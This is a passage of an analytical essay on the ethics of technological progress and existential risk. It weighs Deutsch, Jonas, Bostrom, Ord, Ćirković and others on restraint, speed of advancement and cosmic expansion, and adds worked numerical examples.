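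Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook* quotes Deutsch's description of progress as a journey "whose every step is unsustainable until it is redeemed by the next". One could say the same of a person who repays each loan with a new one, which may or may not be wise, depending on whether the debts are shrinking.

### How a society stays the same

In *The Evolution of Culture*, Deutsch (2023) explains why he thinks static societies are so bad at solving problems. He wrote the essay in 1994 and later adapted it for *The Beginning of Infinity*. He uses the biologist Richard Dawkins's word *meme* for an idea that affects how people behave and can pass from one person to another.

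Deutsch calls memes rational if they last because people examine them and find them true or useful, and he thinks they lead to constant change. For example, people who know that a fruit is poisonous may try it on their enemies, and later find that small doses work as medicine. Other memes last by making people unable to criticise them, as when a religion teaches children to feel guilty about doubt. Deutsch argues that a society can stay the same for centuries only if it relies mostly on memes of this second kind. Adults have to stifle creativity in children, because police and inquisitors act only after someone has had a new idea. Deutsch (2019) applies the same reasoning to hunter-gatherers, whose elders could pass on their lore accurately only by suppressing attempts to improve it.

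Deutsch infers this suppression mainly from the lack of progress. He reasons that people always wanted less hunger and pain, and that any improvement would have spread, so nobody can have thought of one. But small populations could also explain the lack of progress. If one person in 10,000 has a useful new idea in their lifetime, a community of 500 would get one about every twenty generations, or five hundred years, and might lose it if the inventor died young.

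Even if Deutsch is right about static societies, his argument doesn't apply to every society of constant scale. People in Mill's stationary state would keep arguing and inventing, although they might learn more slowly if their research budgets never grew.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–93) thought modern technology required restraint. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he observes that older moral theories dealt mostly with people living near one another, because human actions had little effect on the distant future. Now that people can damage the whole biosphere, he thinks they have a duty to act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. The word "genuine" excludes a future in which human beings survive but can no longer take responsibility for anything.

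Jonas bases this duty on a theory of nature in which living things have purposes and it is better for purposes to exist than not. He does not base it on the rights of future people, since people who don't exist yet have no rights. Deriving a duty from a theory of nature is open to the same objection as effective accelerationism's appeal to the "will of the universe", but many people who reject Jonas's theory would still accept the duty.

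Jonas's main target is the programme of Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted science to give people power over nature so that they could live better. Jonas thinks the programme is dangerous because it succeeded. Fertiliser, for example, lets farmers feed more people, but once the population has grown, many would starve without it. People can no longer stop using their power over nature, so Jonas says they now need power over that power, which only society as a whole could exercise. If power is the capacity to bring about what one aims at, a civilization that cannot stop using its technology is less powerful than it appears.

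Jonas says that when nobody can tell whether a technology will turn out well or badly, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. He argues that evolution can tolerate mistakes because it proceeds by small steps, whereas people may be unable to reverse the large steps they take with technology. He also compares large technological projects to bets. A person may stake her own savings, and a government may risk everything to save its country from destruction, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity on making life better. Jonas would therefore refuse a project with a 99 per cent chance of doubling everyone's well-being and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, whatever its expected value.

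It is unclear how to apply the rule when both choices have a bad forecast. Research on viruses might help someone start a plague, but without it a natural plague might kill just as many people. Since Jonas allows great risks to avoid a greater evil, Deutsch could accept the rule and say that all inquiry is insurance against such evils. They would then have to argue, without help from the rule, about which disaster was more likely.

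Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a more specific proposal in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single organism could become a billion in a month if its numbers doubled every day. Joy doubted that anyone could build adequate shields. In a passage that Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) quotes, he wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. This is difficult because people often use the same knowledge for both helpful and harmful purposes. Knowing how a virus enters human cells, for example, helps a biologist design a vaccine, but it also helps them design a worse virus.

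### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

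A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed every physics department, but the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

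According to Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless they have left the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes or solve the gravest problems among themselves, and people have the usual wide range of motives, including in a few cases a wish to destroy. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so it includes catastrophes less severe than human extinction.

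Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could have this result.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
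| Careful people go ahead without seeing a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into another form of matter |

A technology can have dangers hidden even from the experts developing it. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

Bostrom considers four remedies. He rejects a complete halt to technology as unrealistic and disastrous, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours *differential technological development*, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would achieve little against weapons that anyone can make. Suppose it would take between 1 and 10,000 willing attackers to devastate civilization, with each tenfold range equally likely. With 10,000 such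 people, devastation is certain, and if moral education halves their number, the chance is still about 92 per cent.

That leaves very effective policing within states and strong government above them. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitoring the feeds for signs of an attack. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably accept the jailing of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters in the world, the system could stay within that ratio only if it accused at most one innocent person in 10,000.

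The political dangers would be much greater. A tyrant could use the tags to make rebellion impossible, and people who knew someone might be watching would take fewer risks with their opinions. If a world government fell under the control of a harmful ideology, there would be no other country to show that a better way was possible. Building the system but leaving it switched off would reduce these dangers, not remove them. Waiting to build it until a black ball appears might be too late, since construction takes years and the warning might come only days before an attack. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He says it gives people a reason to want surveillance and global government, but he doesn't claim that this reason outweighs the others.

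### Whether drawing more balls makes the urn safer

In his interview with Walker, Deutsch calls Bostrom's argument a recipe for totalitarianism and, worse, for the destruction of civilization. He argues that only the rapid growth of knowledge can rescue people from dangers they haven't foreseen, so slowing it down is also risky. He thinks Bostrom's urn metaphor is misleading because each white ball reduces the number of black ones.

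This is false of a real urn. If one ball in a thousand is black, the chance of drawing it is 1 in 1,000 at first and 1 in 500 after five hundred white balls have been removed. Deutsch must mean that discoveries change the colour of the balls still inside. A quick way of making vaccines could turn a deadly virus from black to grey. Other discoveries could have the opposite effect. Cheap equipment for making DNA, for example, could turn a harmless scientific article into instructions for a weapon. Neither the urn nor Deutsch's correction shows which effect is larger.

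Deutsch also argues from history that nature or other people destroyed almost every earlier civilization, and he thinks a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation would have saved them. None, he argues, perished from too much science. Bostrom agrees that no civilization has clearly destroyed itself with its own inventions, but he attributes this to luck. This history is weak evidence either way, because no earlier civilization had science capable of killing everyone.

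Even individual cases are open to dispute. According to a Times Higher Education review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, he treats Easter Island as a closed society that suppressed change. Bostrom cites Jared Diamond's view that the islanders caused their own decline by cutting down their forests. But in 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found no sign in ancient genomes that the population had collapsed before Europeans arrived.

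Deutsch also argues that while a few people might work on destroying civilization, many more could work on protecting it. Having more defenders helps when a defence is possible, as with vaccines, but much less if a single attacker can succeed before anyone reacts. Decades of work have not produced a reliable shield against nuclear missiles.

His claim that stopping is also a gamble is more convincing. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the movement against nuclear power as an example. Its supporters did not campaign for coal, but people still wanted more electricity, and much of what reactors didn't supply came from coal. The claim is a strong argument against a general halt, which Bostrom also opposes, but a weaker one against giving up a single line of research whose dangers people can already describe.

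### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have recently asked for such a halt. The molecules of life can take left-handed or right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. In "Confronting risks of mirror life" (*Science*, December 2024), Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues asked that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support the attempt.

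They feared that human, animal and plant immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, because the molecules that detect and break up an invader fit only ordinary proteins. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many nutrients also have a handedness, so mirror bacteria would find less to eat, but they could use the nutrients that have none. The scientists thought it would be at least a decade before anyone could make a mirror bacterium. Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up.

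Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Few people defended making mirror bacteria, but many disagreed about the research steps that lead to them. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help chemists make drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also be a large part of a mirror cell. The Chinese biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping this molecular work. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* said there was still no international plan to deal with the danger.

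The scientists gave priority to the bad forecast, as Jonas recommends, but they could make that forecast only because of earlier research on immunity and mirror-image molecules. Restraint also meant giving up little, because no company sells mirror bacteria and chemists can make small mirror-image drugs without them. Restraint will be harder to maintain once many laboratories can make the bacteria. If ten could, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead regardless, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65 per cent.

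### When people have held back before

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects cases that suggest people don't always build what they can, contrary to what sceptics often say, and asks whether restraint might be possible for advanced AI. Between 31 and 38 countries at least seriously considered a nuclear weapons programme, but most ended up without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust.

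Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because existing weapons are better known than abandoned plans. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This is a fair warning, but the cases differ greatly. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, so that delay involved no restraint. Cost ended the nuclear-powered aeroplane as much as caution did. Only a few cases reflect real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion, and those are the ones that would help a government trying to stop a useful technology.

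Governments can also cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Maas himself doubts that the past offers a reliable method for restraining AI. People have found it easiest to give up technologies that took a long time to develop, earned nothing during development and belonged to a single institution, and AI has few of these features.

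### Dynamism and stable rules

The American writer Virginia Postrel described a wider political division in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). *Dynamists* want a world of constant experiment and competition, in which nobody plans the result. *Stasists* want to control change, either by restoring an admired past or by having experts direct the future. Her division cuts across left and right, since a conservative and an environmentalist may both want to stop a new kind of farming.

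In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, used the contrast to criticise people who share her worries about AI. She thought many of their proposals, such as allowing only a few closely supervised companies to build advanced systems, favoured stasis and could concentrate power. She wanted to manage the risks in ways that left more room for experiment. Bostrom's tags and world government would be an extreme example of the stasis and concentrated power that worry her.

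Some people who worry about AI reply that dynamism itself depends on predictability. Postrel wants rules that let people make lasting, enforceable commitments, and people make such commitments only if they expect the rules to last long enough. Suppose two countries each gain 3 units a year while both keep an agreement. If one breaks it, that country gains 5 units that year, but both gain only 1 unit a year afterwards. If there is a 90 per cent chance each year that the situation will continue for another, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 units and breaking it is worth 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14. If the chance is only 40 per cent, keeping it is worth 5 units and breaking it about 5.7. With these payoffs, rapid change makes cheating worthwhile once it pushes that chance below half, even if neither country has become less trustworthy.

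Stable rules don't always require stable technology. Much of contract law has survived two centuries of invention. But other arrangements depend on particular technical facts. Nuclear deterrence works partly because neither side can find all the other's submarines. A device that located them would give both sides a reason to strike first, even if no treaty changed.

The critics of unrestricted dynamism therefore want people to build houses, railways and power stations freely, but to decide together before developing technologies that could change many parts of life at once. It is hard to tell beforehand which technologies those are. Cars looked like faster carriages, but they also let young people court out of sight of their families and neighbours, and few people in 1900 would have thought to ask for a public decision about that.

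## How fast to advance: Bostrom's and Ord's calculations

People who stop to decide together whether they want a technology have to wait longer for its benefits. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much is lost by waiting to reach other stars. Nobody is near enough to use the light of countless stars, and he assumes that an advanced civilization could use it to support happy lives. Each year of delay therefore means losing a year of such lives.

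### What a second of delay costs

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, it could hold 10^23 people at once. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so if a life lasts a century, each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives. Bostrom's larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds, that a star could power 10^42 operations a second, and that a brain needs about 10^17. The loss is then about 10^29 lives a second. He says the exact figures don't matter as long as they are huge.

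Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, despite this apparently overwhelming case for speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would be about equally valuable throughout a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years (1 per cent of a billion). People can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades, so even a slight effect on the chance of reaching the stars matters more. Bostrom used the paper's title for the loss from delay, but writers who cite it now often use the title for the loss from extinction, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes.

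The argument also works for non-utilitarians who value friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as they think twice as much of these is much better than half as much and that when they exist makes little difference. It is weaker for someone who cares only about fundamental discoveries, because a discovery such as gravitation can be made only once, however many physicists there are.

### If only existing people count

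Some philosophers hold a *person-affecting* view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. On the version Bostrom considers, the trillions of lives lost through delay don't matter, because the people who would have lived them never exist. Extinction is bad because it kills people who are alive, but old age kills them too. His 2003 paper already concluded that someone with this view should care about speed as well as safety, since new medicine might arrive in time to save people now living.

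Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out for artificial intelligence far more capable than people. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07 per cent of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die each year, so life expectancy would be about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

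(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

Waiting can also make the launch of superintelligence safer. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 50 per cent and research lowers it by a tenth each year. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay as 9.4 years, by which time the risk would be about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would lower it by about 2 percentage points, but each person's 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year, and so missing a launch with an 81 per cent chance of success, would roughly cancel that benefit.

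Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait longer. If other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilization each year, the same arithmetic gives a wait of about 38 years, until the risk of launching was below 1 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would have reason to accept a higher risk.

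In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. The best course in these models is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless counts the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*.

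In LessWrong's discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Kulveit objected that counting years of healthy life omits much of what existing people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he wasn't defending the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it may be one part of a sound ethics, and that governments already do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. This seems right, since by the same calculation people in the Middle Ages should have accepted a 90 per cent chance of human extinction for a 10 per cent chance of living for a thousand years.

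Another commenter pointed out that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in servitude, which might be worse than death. If every failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a success would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent. Others asked why Bostrom gave so little attention to slowing ageing without superintelligence. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it worth waiting longer.

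### Ord's curve

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom assumes that speed is good and asks whether safety is better. Ord examines that assumption in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*. He represents the future as a curve, *v*(*t*), that gives the value humanity achieves at each time *t*. The value can come from happiness, knowledge or anything else, as long as amounts at different times can be added. If humanity ends at time *T*, the value of its future is the area under the curve from 0 to *T*.

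An *advancement* moves the whole curve earlier, so people reach every later stage sooner by the same amount. Ord means progress of every kind, including moral and social. He thinks that advancing all of it by a year might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year, so realistic projects would advance it by days at most.

If people advance by *d* years, they skip the next *d* years of the curve, worth about *v*(0) × *d*. When humanity has an exogenous end, such as the death of the Sun, they get *d* extra years at the final level in exchange, and the future changes in value by about

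(*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)) × *d*.

If humanity's end is endogenous, such as a war fought with some future weapon, advancing progress by *d* years also brings the end *d* years sooner. Humanity then loses about *v*(0) × *d* and gains nothing in exchange.

Suppose value rises steadily from 1 unit a year to 5 over a century. The average is 3, so the century is worth 300 units. Advancing by one year then has these effects:

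| | Total value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 300 | |
| One year's advancement, exogenous end | 304 | +4 |
| One year's advancement, endogenous end | about 299 | about −1 |

The skipped year is worth 1.02 units. With an exogenous end, people replace that year with one worth 5.02, assuming the curve would have kept rising. With an endogenous end, they reach the best years sooner but do not get more of them. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

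The length of the future hardly affects these results. If value stayed at 5 for a million years after the century of growth, advancing by a year would still gain only about 4 units. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a million would gain about 5, because it applies to the whole five million units. Ord thinks that would be much easier than advancing by a year. His model therefore agrees with Bostrom's earlier conclusion. Settling the stars sooner may be worth an astronomical amount, because the final level would be so high, but the value of survival grows with both the height of the curve and its length.

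A lasting increase in the speed of progress has a larger effect than an advancement, because people get further and further ahead of where they would have been. In the same example, making all progress 1 per cent faster would gain about 2 units with an exogenous end and lose about 3 with an endogenous one, and both figures grow with the length of the future. Cowen's argument from compounding is about this kind of change. But Ord doubts that many such changes are lasting. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so a people who had invented it a century earlier would probably have advanced progress by a century rather than permanently speeding it up.

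### Objections and replies

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord points out that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives, but can't tell from this evidence whether it has also brought humanity's end closer. He doesn't claim that advancing progress is bad, but he thinks economists missed this problem because they often model progress as continuing forever. If progress never ends, there is always another year to replace the one that people skip, which reminds him of a Ponzi scheme.

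Discounting future well-being would restore a reason to advance faster, because the best years would come sooner, even if there were fewer years in total. Ord replies that progress would then be good only because society cared too little about the people who lose out. Cowen could not defend speed this way, because he rejects discounting well-being.

Ord argues that progress can do little to postpone humanity's end by protecting people from natural disasters, because there is little natural risk to remove. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and the fossil record suggests that its natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 a century. He thinks the dangers people create are larger and that progress seems to be adding to them.

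A better reply concerns the risks that people run each year they spend at a particular stage of technology. Suppose a civilization faces such a risk only now, and an advancement lets it skip a year of the danger. In the worked example, the skipped year is worth about 1 unit and the rest of the future about 299, so skipping it is worthwhile if the risk in that year is above about 0.34 per cent. With a much longer future, a far smaller risk would be enough. But if the danger comes from each new invention, advancing faster only brings the same dangers sooner. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell add that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer, so faster growth might lower the total risk.

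Ord is also open to advancing protective technologies or moral progress ahead of the rest, but doesn't count this as a defence of progress in general. If advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. Some people say that a society needs steady growth to remain stable. Ord finds this plausible, but this argument might support faster growth in an economy growing at 2 per cent a year and not in one growing at 5 per cent.

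*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts Ord's distinction but argues that worlds with an exogenous end probably hold more of the value at stake. A civilization that survives until an outside event destroys it has probably lasted longer, governed itself better and spread further through space. People should therefore advance technological progress as though their own end will be exogenous, even if the two kinds of end are equally likely.

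Ord's formula supports part of this argument. If the chance of an exogenous end is *p*, advancing is good on average when *p* × *v*(*T*) is greater than *v*(0), where *v*(*T*) is the final level in the worlds with an exogenous end. In the worked example *p* must be above 20 per cent, and Ord notes that 10 per cent would be enough if the final years were ten times as good as the present. But the formula doesn't include the length of the future, so a civilization that lasted a billion years longer with the same final level would gain no more from a year's advancement. Better government and settlement of space strengthen the case for advancing only if they raise the final level.

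The essay also acknowledges that endogenous ends might be far more probable than exogenous ones. If they were 15 times as likely, the final level would have to be more than 16 times the present one. That requirement is easy to meet if humanity fills a supercluster and value rises with population, but hard to meet if people stay on Earth.

The essay also mentions a more serious problem, which is that haste could cause a catastrophe that would otherwise never happen. In the million-year example, a year's advancement gains 4 units, so it would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of extinction by even one in a million. People who believe the vulnerable world hypothesis would expect some advances to raise that chance by much more.

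### If growth itself has final value

Ord's curve can represent many kinds of value, but neither he nor Bostrom considers someone who values growth for its own sake. The following derivation is original to this report.

Suppose that each unit of growth in a civilization's capability, *K*, adds the same value whenever it happens. Total growth is then the final level minus the starting level, *K*(*T*) − *K*(0), however fast the rise, as with the two civilizations that each climbed from 10 units to 100. Total continuous percentage growth also depends only on these two levels, because it adds up to the natural logarithm of *K*(*T*)/*K*(0), which is about 1.6 for a rise from 1 to 5. Valuing growth in proportion to its amount therefore gives no reason for haste unless speed changes the final level.

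A year's advancement therefore makes little difference to someone who values growth in this way. With an endogenous end, the civilization still goes from 1 to 5. The first year's growth happens in an early burst instead of being lost, so the loss that Ord found disappears. With an exogenous end, capability reaches 5.04 instead of 5 if it is still rising, but there is no gain if it has already reached a ceiling.

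Speed can change the final level in several ways. If an asteroid will strike in a hundred years, capability will reach 9 by then if it rises by 0.08 a year, instead of 5 if it rises by 0.04. Haste also helps if usable resources are disappearing while people wait, as in Bostrom's example of the stars. But if haste makes a catastrophe more likely before the civilization reaches its highest level, someone who values growth has a reason to slow down.

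Other ways of valuing growth do favour one speed over another. The table compares a steady rise from 1 to 5 over a hundred years with the same rise over fifty years, followed by fifty years without growth.

| What someone values | Hundred-year rise | Fifty-year rise | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total growth | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Growth discounted by 2% a year | 1.7 | 2.5 | Faster |
| High rates (yearly rise squared, then added up) | 0.16 | 0.32 | Faster |
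| Years in which there is growth | 100 | 50 | Slower |
| Level of capability, added up over time | 300 | 400 | Faster |

Someone who values high growth rates in themselves has a reason to grow fast but not to start soon, since a fifty-year rise at the end of the century scores the same 0.32. Fitting all the growth into one day and then stopping forever would score even higher, though few people who value growth would want that. Discounting gives a reason to start soon, but it needs a separate defence. The last row gives the most familiar reason for haste, but that reason depends on the value of being capable rather than the value of growth.

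People might also care about how much growth they live to see, as Dourado does. Someone with forty years left would see a rise of 1.6 in the slower history and 3.2 in the faster one. But people born after the fiftieth year of the faster history would see none. If the population stayed constant, advancing faster would give more growth to people alive now and less to their descendants, without changing the total summed over everyone.

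The sum also has to stop just before the civilization ends. If the final collapse to zero counted as negative growth, total growth would be −*K*(0) in every possible history, and nothing people did could improve it. Even when the sum excludes the collapse, someone who valued only growth would have no reason to keep a civilization going once its capability had stopped rising, although Bostrom and Ord would place most of the future's value in the long period that follows.

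## How far to expand: Ćirković's two models of an advanced civilization

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilization would use the light of every star within reach. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks it would more probably stay close to home. He doubts that it would still want to leave, though he grants that it could.

### Kardashev's scale

Astronomers who search for other civilizations often rank them by the power they use, on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

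| Type | What the civilization uses | Power in watts |
|---|---|---|
| I | The energy available on a planet | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| II | The whole output of its star | about 4 × 10^26 |
| III | The output of a whole galaxy | about 4 × 10^37 |

Kardashev set Type I near the power that humanity used in 1964, and later writers raised it. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts, so they have not reached Type I by the later definition. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reports a calculation that if energy use rose by 2.3 per cent a year, people would need the Sun's whole output within 1,350 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. They could not reach all those stars in time, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

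The scale measures how much energy a civilization uses, regardless of how efficiently it uses it. A town that replaces its street lamps with ones that need a tenth of the power moves down the scale, although its streets are just as bright. Ćirković thinks the scale misleads astronomers because the most efficient civilizations may be the hardest to see.

### The empire-state and the city-state

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) compares two models, which he admits are extreme. The *empire-state* treats every limit as something to overcome. It spreads from star to star, using the resources of an ever larger region and moving towards Type III. The *city-state* stays in its own planetary system, perhaps fetching materials from nearby ones, and tries to do more with what it has, above all with its computers. Physics sets some of its limits, and the city-state chooses others because growing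 past a certain size would make it less efficient. The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so a question sent there would take more than eight years to get a reply, and a mind with parts at several stars would think very slowly.

The city-state therefore keeps a roughly constant scale, but its technology can keep changing and it can remain interested in the rest of the universe. Ćirković expects it to watch the galaxy with telescopes and tiny probes, much as Greek cities kept agents abroad.

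Ćirković's main argument for the city-state is that an advanced civilization would have little motive to expand. Animals fill empty habitats and leave many offspring because natural selection favoured ancestors that did. Ćirković expects advanced civilizations to be *postbiological*, consisting for example of minds that run on computers. Such minds would have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect. Better technology would let them get more from the matter they already had, and those who wanted to control their surroundings could reshape a simulated landscape more easily than a real one. They need not leave even when their star died. Fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into energy, and Ćirković says they could draw at least ten times as much from the dead star's gravity.

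He also expects travel between stars to remain expensive, and cites Spain and Portugal as empires that cost more than they brought in. This argument is weaker for machines than for settlers. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large nuclear power station produces in half a day. Launching and stopping the probe would take more energy than that, but still only a tiny fraction of what a civilization anywhere near Type II would have available.

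The ethical argument concerns planets that already have life. In 2003, NASA steered its Galileo spacecraft into Jupiter so it couldn't carry microbes to the moon Europa. Ćirković thinks that colonists would almost certainly destroy the ecosystems they found, and that taking resources from another intelligent species would be aggression. This is a good reason to leave some planets alone, but it doesn't apply to lifeless ones.

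Ćirković fears that a civilization with large colonizing forces could turn them on its own citizens. He accepts that tyranny threatens both models and claims only a slight advantage for the city-state. Even that advantage is doubtful, because a tyrant's orders would take years to reach a colony around another star, while a city-state's citizens would have nowhere to flee.

Ćirković then considers why we see no other civilizations. Half of the Earth-like planets in the Milky Way are probably at least 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, so other civilizations have had time to build empires that we could see. Ivliev describes an infrared survey that found no galaxy obviously dominated by a civilization's waste heat. City-states would explain this, since we couldn't see them from here. But the sky would look the same if no other civilizations existed, and Ćirković says the astronomical evidence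 isn't conclusive in itself.

Ćirković calls his argument from human history his weakest. City-states have been far more common than empires, of which he counts no more than two dozen, and he thinks city-states have the longer tradition. He adds that arguments from history for the opposite conclusion are just as weak. His examples also raise a difficulty, because Athens and many other city-states lost their independence to larger powers.

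### Whether the urge to expand would survive

Ćirković directs his main criticism at transhumanists, who want technology to free people from their biological limits. Many of them explain human conquest and colonization by natural selection, yet they expect postbiological descendants to keep colonizing. He describes this as "new means toward old ends". He thinks that if the urge to expand came from competition between genes, it should fade once that competition ends.

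The charge works against the argument that our descendants will colonize the galaxy simply because life has always spread. It doesn't show that they will lose the urge to expand. A desire can outlast the conditions that produced it, as the taste for sweetness has. If a woman who longs to see other worlds copies her mind onto a computer, the copy will presumably long to see them too. The copy could edit that desire out, but it would need a reason to.

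Selection could also start again without genes. Suppose one computer-based mind in a million copies itself every year, its copies do the same, and the other minds never copy themselves. After twenty years, the copiers will make up just over half the population. Ćirković mentions easy copying as a sign that these minds will have escaped biological pressures. But unless they agree to limit it, it would create a similar pressure.

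A third reply is that minds with no urge to expand for its own sake may still want to, because resources help with almost any goal. Ćirković himself co-wrote a paper that assumes this, nine years after *Against the Empire*. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) reason that more matter and energy would help a civilization produce more happiness, knowledge or nearly anything else it valued.

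They use this assumption to offer another explanation for why we see no signs of other civilizations. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its final temperature, about 10^30 times lower, and the same energy will be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits. A patient civilization might therefore gather resources early and then *aestivate*, or sleep through the warm season. It would expand like the empire-state and then save energy like the city-state.

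Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected in 2019 that computers can already get rid of their entropy in other ways, so civilizations would gain nothing by waiting. Even if they are right, resources are as useful as before.

The assumption that nearly all goals benefit from more resources is plausible, but the benefit may be very small. People who wanted to keep one city beautiful might find a second star useful as a reserve, but they would gain almost nothing from a billionth star. Sandberg and colleagues themselves make an exception for values that depend on contact, such as knowledge shared across a whole civilization. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant regions off from one another, so spreading far beyond a supercluster would do little for these values.

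### Who would end up with the stars

Even if Ćirković is right about nearly every civilization, the few exceptions could still end up with most of the stars. Suppose a galaxy of 100 billion stars has a thousand civilizations, and 999 of them keep to one star each while the other expands and takes all the rest. Those 999 would together have about one star in every hundred million.

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, models the spread of such exceptions on the bubbles that form and grow in boiling liquid. A civilization that can make a self-copying probe has to build only the first one. In his view, those that decide to expand "will end up controlling essentially all of the resources of the universe". He assumes this in the model, so the model is not independent evidence for it, though it follows fairly directly if the probes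 work and nobody stops them.

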